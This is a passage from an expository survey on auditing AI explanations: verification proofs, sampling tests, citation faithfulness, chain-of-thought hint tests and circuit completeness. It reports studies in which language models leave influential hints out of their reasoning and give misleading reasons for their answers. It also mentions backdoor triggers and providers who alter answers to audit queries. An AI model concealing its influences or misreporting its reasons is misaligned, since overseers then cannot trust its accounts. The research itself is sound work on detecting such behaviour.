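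Another approach is to design the model so that proofs are easier. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the results. The features don't interact, so their worst-case effects also add up. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reduces the number of verifier queries from one per feature to roughly the logarithm of the number of features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) allows some interactions and needs queries in proportion to the number of features, though finding the smallest possible explanation remains harder. That paper, from November 2026, also states that verifiers still don't scale to state-of-the-art networks.

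### What a proof leaves open

A proof about small pixel changes doesn't cover a swapped background. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Moving a goldfinch from a forest to a snowfield changes most background pixels by hundreds of times as much. The algorithm may therefore leave a pixel out of the explanation even though a change that large would matter a great deal. Explanations also grow quickly as the permitted change increases. In Bassan and colleagues' digit network, the average explanation grew from 59 pixels at a permitted change of 0.007 to 219 at 0.012. Letting every pixel take any value would cover all backgrounds, but it would also cover every possible pattern of noise, and for most image networks the explanation would probably grow to include nearly the whole picture.

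An explanation can guarantee the predicted class without guaranteeing that the model stays confident in it. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, studied boosted trees, models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. For each explanation, they used a solver to find the lowest confidence among all inputs that match it. On Spambase, a dataset of emails with 57 features, the model's average confidence in one of the two classes was 0.92. The usual explanations for that class fixed about 13 features, and the lowest confidence averaged only 0.52, just above the 0.5 at which the class changes. Changing the other 44 or so features could therefore bring the confidence close to 0.5 without changing the class, although some of the worst combinations may never occur in a real email.

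Chagas and colleagues then required explanations to preserve 75 percent of the original score. The guaranteed confidence rose to 0.89, and the explanations grew to about 19 features. In 1 to 34 percent of cases, depending on the dataset and class, they found another explanation of the same size with a better guarantee.

A minimum alone can miss suppression. With a debt between 0 and 1.4, the lending score can go as low as 4.17 and as high as 10. The actual score is 5, so the minimum suggests that the debt hardly matters, while the maximum shows that removing it would double the score. An auditor should ask the solver for both. Bassan and colleagues describe a version for numerical outputs that limits movement in either direction:

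|*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ δ

If δ is 1, the lending score must stay between 4 and 6, and the proof holds only for debts between 0.67 and 1.5.

The verifier may also reach its time limit without an answer, in which case the standard algorithm keeps the feature fixed to be safe. On De Palma and colleagues' largest network for the digits, this algorithm took about four hours per image and left 452 of 784 pixels in the explanation. The verifier had found no counterexample for any of these pixels, so there was no evidence that any mattered. De Palma and colleagues' alternative sorts the pixels into those it can prove safe to vary, those with a counterexample, and those it can't decide. It lets the undecided pixels keep varying in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. This version took 74 minutes and put 457 pixels in the explanation, 207 with a counterexample and 249 undecided.

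An explanation that keeps too many pixels fixed is less informative but still sufficient. An auditor asking about one particular highlighted region can't add pixels to it, so if the check times out, the auditor still doesn't know whether anything outside the region matters.

### Random testing with queries only

Someone without the parameters has to try examples. Suppose a share *p* of all the changes the auditor might make outside the highlighted region would flip the decision. The chance that *n* independent random draws all miss such a change is

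(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1 percent, the chance of seeing no flip in *n* draws is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 percent at *n* = 299. So 299 draws give the auditor a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one flip.

| Share of changes that flip the decision | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing a flip | Draws for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
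| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

For small shares, a quick estimate for the middle column is 3 divided by *p*.

If none of 299 draws flips the decision, then at the usual 5 percent significance level the auditor can reject the hypothesis that 1 percent or more of possible draws would flip it. The probability that this share is below 1 percent also depends on how plausible a larger share was before the test, so it need not be 95 percent.

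The share depends on how the auditor draws the changes. If the auditor draws debts evenly between 0 and 2, a quarter of them exceed 1.5 and flip the decision, so 11 draws are enough for a 95 percent chance of seeing a flip. If the auditor draws debts between 0 and 1.4, no number of draws will produce a flip. The draws also have to be independent. An auditor learns far less from 299 crops of the same forest photograph than from 299 unrelated backgrounds.

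This kind of test misses rare triggers. Suppose someone has tampered with a classifier's training so that it outputs "goldfinch" whenever a certain sticker appears in the corner of the photograph. The sticker is a four-by-four grid of squares, each black or white, so there are 65,536 possible patterns. Even an auditor who knew the sticker's exact position and tried random patterns there would need about 196,000 draws for a 95 percent chance of hitting the right one. Ordinary backgrounds would almost never contain it.

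A search that follows changes in the score can find some influences much faster than random draws. But if 15 correct squares have no more effect than none, the search has no change in the score to follow. A completed proof over the full range of those pixels would cover every pattern, including the sticker.

Harmless training can also produce rare effects, such as the few unusually powerful insect backgrounds that Xiao and colleagues found. A random sample estimates how often the area outside the highlighted region matters, but an auditor who wants to know that area's worst effect has to search for it.

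All of this assumes that the provider answers honestly. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) considers audits that compare how a model treats two groups of people. In an ordinary query-based audit, a provider who recognizes the auditor's questions can alter just those answers. Under the proposed remedy, the auditor reads a random selection from a much larger set without revealing which items were selected, so the provider would have to change answers throughout the set. Tests of outside influence look especially easy to recognize because they repeatedly show the same bird's head on different backgrounds.

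### Only past decisions and explanations

Rejected applicants who pool their letters can't send the model new inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how much such a group could learn. Their auditor receives a random sample of inputs from the population, with the model's decision and the explanation for each.

They treat an explanation of an input *x* as a region *R*, a set of inputs that includes *x*, paired with a simple rule *g* that is supposed to match the model *f* throughout *R*. A claim that the highlighted features suffice fits this form, with *R* containing every input that shares those features and *g* always giving the same decision.

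Two quantities describe each explanation:

local loss = Pr[*g*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x′*) | *x′* is in *R*]

local mass = Pr[*x′* is in *R*]

In both, *x′* is a random member of the population. Suppose one of 10,000 applicants receives the explanation "approved because your income is between 3,000 and 3,500". In the records, 200 applicants have such incomes, and the lender refused 30 of them. The estimated local mass is 200 / 10,000 = 0.02, and the estimated local loss is 30 / 200 = 0.15.

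The locality λ of an explanation method is the smallest local mass among all its explanations, so a single very specific explanation makes λ tiny.

The auditor chooses a threshold γ, such as 0.1, and estimates the share of explanations whose local loss is at least γ. An average loss would be less useful, because a few terrible explanations can produce the same average as many mediocre ones. The auditor tolerates an error of up to ε₁ in the threshold and ε₂ in the share.

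Their lower bound says that, for any way of analysing the records and almost any continuous population, some model and some explanation method will defeat the auditor. With

*n* ≤ *c*₀ / (ε λ^(1 − *c*₁ε))

records, the auditor's estimate is wrong with a probability of at least one third. Here ε is the larger of the two tolerances, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ are fixed constants. When ε is small, the exponent is close to 1, so the number of records needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

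Estimating a local loss takes several records from the same region, and a small region rarely contains more than one. Combining weak hints from thousands of regions with one or two records each can also fail. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show this by constructing models for which fewer than about 1/ε records from a region give no information about whether the explanations are good or bad.

This is a worst-case result. Real lenders may use models that are easier to audit than the ones in the proof, but an auditor with only the records can't tell which kind a lender uses.

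Their upper bound shows that large regions make the task possible. The auditor splits the records in two and uses the second half to check the explanations in the first. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, this needs at most

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

records. If γ and ε₁ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000/λ. That is 500,000 records when λ is 0.02, and 10 billion when λ is one in a million.

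Small regions are hard to avoid when inputs have many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model assigns the middle sphere to a different class from the other two. An explanation for a point on the outer sphere consists of a ball around that point and a flat boundary between the classes. In a large ball, the spheres curve too much for a flat boundary to separate them. The explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball unless the ball contains at most a fraction 3^(1 − *d*) of all the data, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that fraction is less than one in a billion.

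*Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) also supports the negative result. It studies how to estimate the average label in a neighbourhood around each point, which auditing an Anchors explanation requires. Tiny regions correspond to its hard cases, where many points lie outside one another's neighbourhoods and records about one point give little information about the rest.

The same problem affects highlighted regions. Suppose an explanation for a loan decision lists ten independent yes-or-no features, with yes and no equally likely for each. Only one applicant in 1,024 matches all ten, so the auditor needs about 20,000 records to expect 20 matches. With 30 such features, the auditor needs over 20 billion. A longer list is more likely to be sufficient but harder to check, so a dishonest provider could make explanations uncheckable by adding details. In the extreme case, the region contains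 only the applicant's own record, and the local loss is zero whatever the model does. For photographs, even a short explanation is too specific, because almost no other picture in the population has exactly the same pixels in the goldfinch's head.

The result covers Anchors directly, and it covers LIME and gradient-based methods if one reads their scores as a linear rule that holds near the input. It leaves out Shapley values because they don't come with a clear region or a local rule. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchors explanations can be auditable for tables with few columns. They stress that a low local loss is necessary for trust but not enough, since a provider can still choose accurate explanations that mislead.

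They conclude that groups of users can't audit explanations of complex models from such records, and that an auditor needs more access, perhaps to the parameters or even the training data, though they leave open exactly which kind. Permission to send new inputs already makes a claim of sufficiency much easier to test. If one record in a million matches the highlighted features, an auditor has to collect about 299 million records to expect 299 matches. With queries, they can copy the highlighted features into 299 new inputs and vary the rest, though the results then describe the variation the auditor chose rather than the natural variation in the population.

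Companies may still refuse to publish the parameters that a proof requires, because a model can be valuable intellectual property. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest appointing a third-party auditor, who could examine the model on behalf of people who don't have access to it.

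## Do a language model's citations and stated reasons name everything that moved its answer?

Chatbots that search the web attach citations to their sentences, and many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. When this text serves as the explanation, the highlighted region is whatever part of the prompt it refers to, such as a cited document or a fact mentioned in the reasoning. The outside is the rest of the prompt, including uncited documents and remarks by the user. Pawar and colleagues tested necessity and sufficiency and found that a model's list of three influential features can omit a stronger one. Longer answers are harder to check because an auditor must first find out which words depended on the prompt.

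### Tracing words back to their context

Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues proposed a method called PECoRe for this in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023). Suppose a model translates "Are they at the hotel?" into French. "They" can become "ils" or, for a group of women, "elles", and only the preceding sentences show which is right.

1. Find the words that depend on the context. With the preceding sentences in the prompt, the model writes "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" The auditor then removes those sentences, makes the model go through the same translation word by word, and compares each word's probability with and without them. "Elles" becomes much less likely, while "hôtel" should hardly change.
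2. Trace each of these words to its source. After "Sont-", the model would have continued with "ils" if it had no context. An attribution method, such as one based on gradients, calculates which words in the preceding sentences favoured "elles" over "ils".

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adapted PECoRe to check citations. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt along with the question. Their version, MIRAGE, measures how far the documents shift the model's predictions at each word of the answer:

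shift = Σ P_with(*w*) × ln(P_with(*w*) / P_without(*w*))

The sum is over every possible next word *w*, and the two probabilities are those of *w* with and without the documents. If only two words were possible and the documents raised the probability of one from 0.1 to 0.6, the shift would be 0.6 ln 6 + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9) = 0.75.

One version of MIRAGE flags a word if its shift is at least one standard deviation above the average for that answer. In a ten-word answer with nine shifts of 0.05 and one of 0.75, the cutoff is 0.33, so MIRAGE flags only the word with the 0.75 shift. If one of the other nine words had a shift of 0.3 instead of 0.05, the cutoff would rise to 0.36 and MIRAGE would not flag that word, although the documents affected it six times as much as the remaining eight. For each flagged word, MIRAGE cites the documents that contain the context words with the highest attribution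 scores.

On 1,144 test cases in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human annotators 83.4 percent of the time with this automatic cutoff, and 86.7 percent when the researchers set the cutoff using 142 annotated examples. The best alternative, which used machine translation and a large model that judges whether a document supports an answer, reached 84.2 percent. But the annotators judged only whether each document supported the answer, so their agreement can't show that MIRAGE finds the documents that influenced the answer. MIRAGE also needs access to the model's internals, which most commercial providers don't give.

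### Citations that are correct but had no effect

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document causally influenced the statement. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes how a correct citation can fail this test. A model can give an answer it learned in training and then cite a retrieved passage that agrees, even though it would have given the same answer without the passage. This is a different fault from leaving out part of the input, because what the model remembers from training is not in the prompt.

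In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave models 800 questions, each with five retrieved passages. When an answer contained a number that also appeared in the passages, often a year, they replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. A model that gave the false number had taken its answer from the passages, and one that repeated the original had answered from memory.

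Between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of these claims came from memory, depending on the model. Among five sizes of one model, the smallest had the lowest rate and the largest had the highest. In the four models with at least three billion parameters, 89 to 100 percent of the claims from memory still had a citation.

The rates depend on how far the false number is from the true one. For one model, the rate was 4.6 percent when the false year was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3 percent when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model may use a passage normally and fall back on memory only when the passage becomes absurd, so the higher figures probably overstate the problem. An early version of the test also left the true year in titles such as "2016 Summer Olympics", which roughly doubled the measured rates. In about a quarter of the cases, the largest model gave both years and added that the source seemed wrong.

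Abbas and colleagues then looked for a way to detect claims the model drew from memory without editing the passages. They scored each method on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ask another model whether the passages support the claim | 0.51 |
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.61 |
| Compare predictions for the whole sentence with and without the passages | 0.67 |
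| Compare predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages | 0.79 |

Removing one passage has little effect if another passage or the model's memory supplies the same fact. The best method resembles the first step of PECoRe, but it mainly detects what the model already knew. One model could produce 220 of its claims without any passages, but it still followed the edited passage for 191 of them. Claims from memory are also so rare that fewer than half of the warnings would be right even at the best setting.

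### Withholding one source at a time

An auditor who can rerun the model has a more direct test. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, define the influence of a source by removal:

1. Ask the question with every source in the prompt and record the answer.
2. Withhold one source and sample four new answers.
3. Count how many of the four match the answer that the source pointed to.

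The source counts as influential if the first answer matched it and at most one of the four does. It counts as not influential if the first answer didn't match it, or if at least three of the four still do. If the first answer matched and exactly two of the four do, the case is not scored.

A language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a single comparison can mistake chance for influence. Suppose a source has no effect, and the model gives the answer that source supports 70 percent of the time. A single rerun would wrongly show influence in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 percent of cases, while the rule with four reruns would do so in about 6 percent. The extra runs help much less with rare answers. If the model gives the answer only 20 percent of the time, both rules are wrong in about 16 percent of cases.

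Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions, each with a tentative suggestion added by a user. In the prompt, they asked each model to end with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none". The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Suggestion named when influential (%) | Suggestion named when not influential (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71 | 65 |
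| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 0 |

The five models not shown named influential suggestions in 8 to 20 percent of cases. GPT-5 mini did best on the first measure, but it named the suggestion almost as often when the suggestion had made no difference, so the user could learn very little from its last line. Results for one kind of source don't apply to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro named only 8 percent of influential user suggestions, but 92 percent of influential answer keys in the system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot's operator writes.

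Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their definition counts a source as non-influential if it only reinforces an answer. If a model always answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, a document with that answer has no measured influence, even if the model drew on it this time. A wrong suggestion that prompts the model to add a correction doesn't count either, because the final answer doesn't match it. Redundant documents also go unnoticed unless the auditor withholds them together.

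### The hint test

The best-known test of written reasoning adds a misleading cue to a question and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the approach to 2023, when researchers found that suggested answers shifted models' choices without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025 a team at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two models that write out long reasoning. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent.

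Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), using 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Add a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option, and ask again.
3. Count the hint as influential if the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. In those cases, check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

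The disclosure rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. It was 69.7 percent over about 10,000 influenced answers. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size did not predict its rate well.

The results varied with the kind of hint and with how Young classified the reasoning. For the first column below, another language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For the second, reasoning with any matching keyword counted, and a panel of three models judged the rest.

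| Hint | Single judge (%) | Keywords, then panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| The answer comes from unauthorized access to the key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but according to the single judge it often didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A disclosure rate therefore means little unless the auditor states what counted as disclosure. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 74.8 percent is almost double the 2025 figure, but this is not good evidence of improvement, because Young's hints were more explicit than the original ones, the criterion for acknowledgment was probably broader, and the model may have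 changed.

If a model names an influence only in its reasoning, someone who reads only the answer won't see it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for keywords.

| Where a keyword appeared | Share of influenced answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4 |
| Reasoning only | 55.4 |
| Answer only | 0.5 |
| Neither | 11.8 |

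In one open-weight model from OpenAI, 93 percent of the influenced responses had a keyword in the reasoning, but none of the 819 answers did. These figures are approximate because keywords such as "source" and "consistent" can easily appear for other reasons, and the count misses paraphrases of the hint. Several newer commercial models show only a summary of their reasoning, which may leave out a hint that the full text mentions.

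Whether a model discloses a cue also depends on how the cue reaches it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that 15 models disclosed a preference more often when it came from the user than when it came from a tool, such as a search program. For 11 of the models, fewer than 5 percent of responses in any condition treated the question as an evaluation, so their reasoning gave little sign that they recognized the hints as part of a test.

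An auditor who plants only hints that point to wrong answers may also overestimate how often a model names the ordinary, useful information behind its answers. Young cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

Models also leave out influences in decisions more realistic than tests with artificial hints. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, o3 and two Claude models, and found that some changes to a scenario substantially altered their decisions without appearing in the reasons they gave. In the first stage, 92 to 100 percent of the stated reasons fell under "expected value", so the label gave little information about what had affected a particular decision. The paper cautions that a changed number is easier to name than changed wording, which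 may partly explain the difference in how often the models disclosed them.

### A worked example, with chance switching

Suppose an auditor adds a hint to 100 questions and 40 answers change to the hinted option. The reasoning mentions the hint in 14 of those 40 cases, so the disclosure rate is 35 percent. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 50 percent.

Some of the 40 answers may have changed by chance. To estimate how many, the auditor asks the 100 questions again without the hint. If 10 answers change to the same options, about 10 of the 40 would probably have changed anyway, and the hint caused only about 30 of the changes.

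The corrected rate depends on how many of the 14 mentions belong to the 10 chance switches, which the auditor can't observe.

| Mentions among the 10 chance switches | Mentions among the 30 real effects | Disclosure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 47 |
| 3.5 (the same rate in both groups) | 10.5 | 35 |
| 10 | 4 | 13 |

The auditor should report the whole range. The first row fits the natural assumption that a model wouldn't credit a hint that did nothing, but the reasoning may mention the hint simply because it is in the prompt. Young limited chance switching by having the model choose its most likely next word each time. Some switching can remain, because adding any sentence can change an uncertain answer. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length would be a better control than repeating the question unchanged.

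The rate also excludes the 60 answers that didn't move to the hinted option. The hint may have raised or lowered the model's confidence in some of them without changing the choice.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Researchers often describe reasoning that omits an influential hint as unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (December 2025), Zaman and Srivastava objected that such reasoning may only be incomplete. A model's calculation involves a vast number of operations, and a few paragraphs have to leave most of them out. What the paragraphs do include may still be true and may still have shaped the answer.

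To test this, they separated two routes by which a hint can act: directly on the answer, or through the reasoning that the model writes after reading it. They used only cases in which the reasoning didn't name the hint. With *P* as the probability of the hinted answer,

direct effect = *P*(hint, old reasoning) − *P*(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = *P*(no hint, new reasoning) − *P*(no hint, old reasoning)

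The old reasoning is what the model wrote without the hint, and the new reasoning is what it wrote with it. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the old reasoning and no hint, 0.30 with the old reasoning and the hint, and 0.45 with the new reasoning and no hint. The hint's direct effect is then 0.20, and its indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 0.35. The new reasoning makes the hinted answer more likely even when the hint isn't in the prompt, so it can't be just a justification added after the fact.

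For hints from a professor, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero in all three small models and on all three sets of questions, and it was often about as large as the direct effect. For hints in metadata tags, the direct effect usually dominated, which suggests that much of the influence bypassed the written reasoning. Results for larger models were mixed. In one, the reasoning written after a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

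In a simpler test, Zaman and Srivastava replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20 percent of the answers whose reasoning had left out the hint, and in one setting it changed 60 percent. The answers that changed had depended on the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't name the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. With a professor's hint, one model had an almost 90 percent chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two small models stayed below 50 percent. They take the increase with more attempts as a sign of incompleteness. This is their weakest evidence, because the chance of at least one mention can only stay the same or rise as attempts are added. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of a mention, 16 attempts have an 81 percent chance of at least one. For metadata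 hints, extra attempts made little difference in the small models, so a single attempt must have mentioned the hint very rarely. In any case, a chatbot user normally sees only one attempt.

The program they used to detect mentions was also poor. It found only 31 percent of the real mentions, and only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real. Their conclusions held when they repeated the three-dot test, and another test that makes a model unlearn individual reasoning steps, on cases where none of the hint's words appeared.

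The mediation results are good evidence that not all such reasoning is made up, but an auditor still needs to know about the cause it omits. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot about a patient and adds that it looks like appendicitis. The chatbot's reasoning lists the symptoms that fit appendicitis, and each of them contributes to its answer. If the chatbot would have answered "kidney stone" without the nurse's remark, it has repeated her own guess, and she may mistake that for a second opinion. Zhou and colleagues likewise point out that an answer that depends on a user's suggestion adds no evidence for that suggestion.

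Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test is a useful measure of reporting. A low disclosure rate justifies concluding that the reasoning leaves out causes the auditor knows about, but it doesn't show that the stated reasons played no part in the answer.

### Fragments inserted into the reasoning

An influence can also enter after the prompt, in the model's reasoning. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, which almost always included Einstein. They inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. The "plausible" sentence gave the misuse of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups as the reason to leave him out, and the "extreme" sentence gave hatred for humans. Afterwards, they asked the model why it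 had left him out.

| Model | Expected item still listed, extreme / plausible (%) | Inserted reason disclosed, extreme / plausible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26 / 44 | 5 / 35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8 / 7 | 18 / 71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 / 14 | 1 / 14 |

Without an inserted sentence, the expected items appeared in more than 99 percent of the lists, so the insertions changed the answers. When asked, the models mostly gave other reasons, such as including a wider range of fields.

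The disclosure rates are probably somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up answers, the same as the number of lists with an insertion, so the follow-ups seem to include cases where the expected item was still on the list. If none of those cases counted as disclosure, DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible reasons would be about 63 percent among the lists that changed, instead of 35 percent. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme reasons only from 5 to 7 percent. The criterion for disclosure was also strict, because the model had to restate the inserted reason and present it as its own.

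### Training models to name what moved them

Training can make models disclose what influenced their answers considerably more often. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that lets a second model predict what the answer would have been without a cue. If the reasoning fails this test, the model being trained rewrites it to state the cue's effect, and the rewrite becomes a training example.

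In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and the prompt includes the user's opinion that it wasn't. Before training, the model mentioned the user's opinion in its reasoning but justified answering "no" on the ground that eating the doughnut was a minor matter. After training, it reasoned that the act was inconsiderate, said it would have answered "yes" without that opinion, and still answered "no".

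On a set of logic problems, the share of cue-driven answers that the second model detected rose from 12 to 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. The improvement was much smaller for cues that argue against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Hase and Potts combine detection and false alarms into one score:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

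Training raised this score from 34 to 72 percent for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53 to 57 percent for cues against one. An auditor who tested the trained model only with cues in favour of an option would therefore overestimate how well its reasoning discloses cues against one.

Zhou and colleagues used training to change the models' final answers instead of their reasoning. They ran each model with and without a source, corrected only the last line of its response to match the source's measured influence, and trained the model on the corrected responses. The table gives the share of user suggestions that each model named before and after training.

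| Model | Influential suggestions named (%) | Non-influential suggestions named (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0 → 86 | 1 → 14 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81 → 94 | 21 → 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 34 → 93 | 14 → 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 44 → 81 | 19 → 12 |

On the larger set of 1,708 questions, the first model improved less, from naming 6 percent of influential suggestions to naming 68 percent. When the same model was trained to state the influence in its reasoning instead, it did so for 80 percent of influential suggestions, but its final answers named none of them.

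Training on one kind of source can make disclosure worse for others. After training on user suggestions alone, the first model almost stopped naming search results, and its ability to tell influential ones from the rest fell from 0.72 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Training on four kinds of source fixed this and helped with some new kinds, but it made almost no difference for notes in the system prompt. Users usually can't see that prompt, so they depend on the model to disclose a note's influence. An auditor with access to the prompt can remove the note and rerun the model. Zhou and colleagues recommend such reruns whenever the stakes are high.

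## When an explanation points to parts of the network, do the other parts matter?

An auditor who has the model's parameters can remove parts of the network as well as parts of the prompt, and so can check explanations that name internal components instead of words or pixels. Researchers use the term "circuit" for a small set of components that they credit with a behaviour. The region outside a circuit is the rest of the network.

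Many papers use a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, as their test case. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The explanation includes 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the units that carry information between words. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

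They scored the model by its logit difference, which is ln(*P*(Mary) / *P*(John)) for this sentence. The average over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

### Switching off the rest of the network

To see what a circuit does alone, an auditor has to ablate everything outside it. The simplest way is to set each outside component's output to zero, but later components may depend on the usual level of that output. Suppose a head outputs 7 for "Mary" and 5 for "John". Zero is far from both values and may disrupt the rest of the network. Mean ablation replaces the output with the average, 6, which keeps the usual level but removes the head's information about which name appeared.

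Every sentence in the original task repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would still carry the information that some name appears twice. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. They also averaged separately for each sentence pattern to preserve information about grammar.

The choice of ablation method can reverse the result of a test. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* considers components that always produce the same nonzero output. A circuit that omits them scores very badly under zero ablation, but very well when their values are taken from another input, because those values are identical. An auditor therefore has to report which replacement they used, as with the baselines for attribution scores.

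With the other heads ablated, the 26 heads kept 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. This tests sufficiency, which researchers in this field call faithfulness.

The test covered only attention heads. GPT-2 small also has MLP layers, which process the information at each word separately, and Wang and colleagues left these intact. In early experiments, ablating any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but ablating all the layers after the first together made the model unable to do the task. So the 26 heads explain how attention contributes, but they depend on a large part of the network that isn't in the circuit.

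### Two measures of circuit completeness

A sufficient circuit can leave out a second one that does the same job. To detect this, Wang and colleagues removed the same components from the circuit and from the full model and compared the two scores:

gap(*K*) = |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

- *C* is the circuit and *M* is the full model.
- *K* is any set of components from the circuit, including none or all of them.
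- *F* is the average score, here the logit difference.

The circuit is complete by this definition if the gap is small for every *K*. Suppose either component A or component B alone is enough for a score of 4, and the explanation names only A. With nothing removed, the circuit and the model both score 4. When the auditor removes A from both, the circuit scores 0 but the model still scores 4.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets *K*, so the team tried only some of them. Random sets and whole groups of similar heads gave small gaps. But a search that built *K* one component at a time to maximize the gap found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the full model's score. The circuit is incomplete by its discoverers' own criterion. The sets with the largest gaps mixed heads with different functions, and what the model was using instead remains unclear.

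They also tested a simpler circuit without the heads that seemed redundant or that worked against the right answer. With nothing removed, its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was within 0.46. But even random removals showed that the simpler circuit was less complete. Its score may have been closer to the model's partly because it left out components that lower the score.

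The second measure needs only one ablation. An auditor removes the whole circuit and sees how much of the behaviour is left:

leftover score = (score without the circuit − score with everything ablated) / (full score − score with everything ablated)

If the full model scores 4, ablating everything gives 1 and ablating only the circuit gives 1.6, the leftover score is (1.6 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.2. The ideal value is 0, because removing a circuit that contains every contributing component lowers the model's score as much as removing everything. Some papers call the leftover score "completeness", so a perfect circuit has a completeness of 0.

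Apart from the scaling, the leftover score is the first measure with *K* equal to the whole circuit. It detects the omission of B in the example above, since the model still scores 4 without A. But it can be zero for a badly incomplete circuit. If a behaviour needs both A and B, removing A alone destroys it, so a circuit containing only A gets a perfect leftover score of zero. The first measure detects this omission even when *K* is empty, because A alone scores nothing. The leftover score can also be zero because the effects of components outside the circuit cancel out.

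### OR, AND and sums

Researchers usually look for a circuit by testing components or connections individually. They can remove each one from a working model, or run the model on altered text and restore each one to the value it had for the original text. For the sentence about Mary and John, the altered text might replace the second "John" with "Alice".

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain why neither test is enough. They built a tiny transformer with two heads that feed a later component. If *x* is the sum of the heads' outputs, the later component calculates one of three functions:

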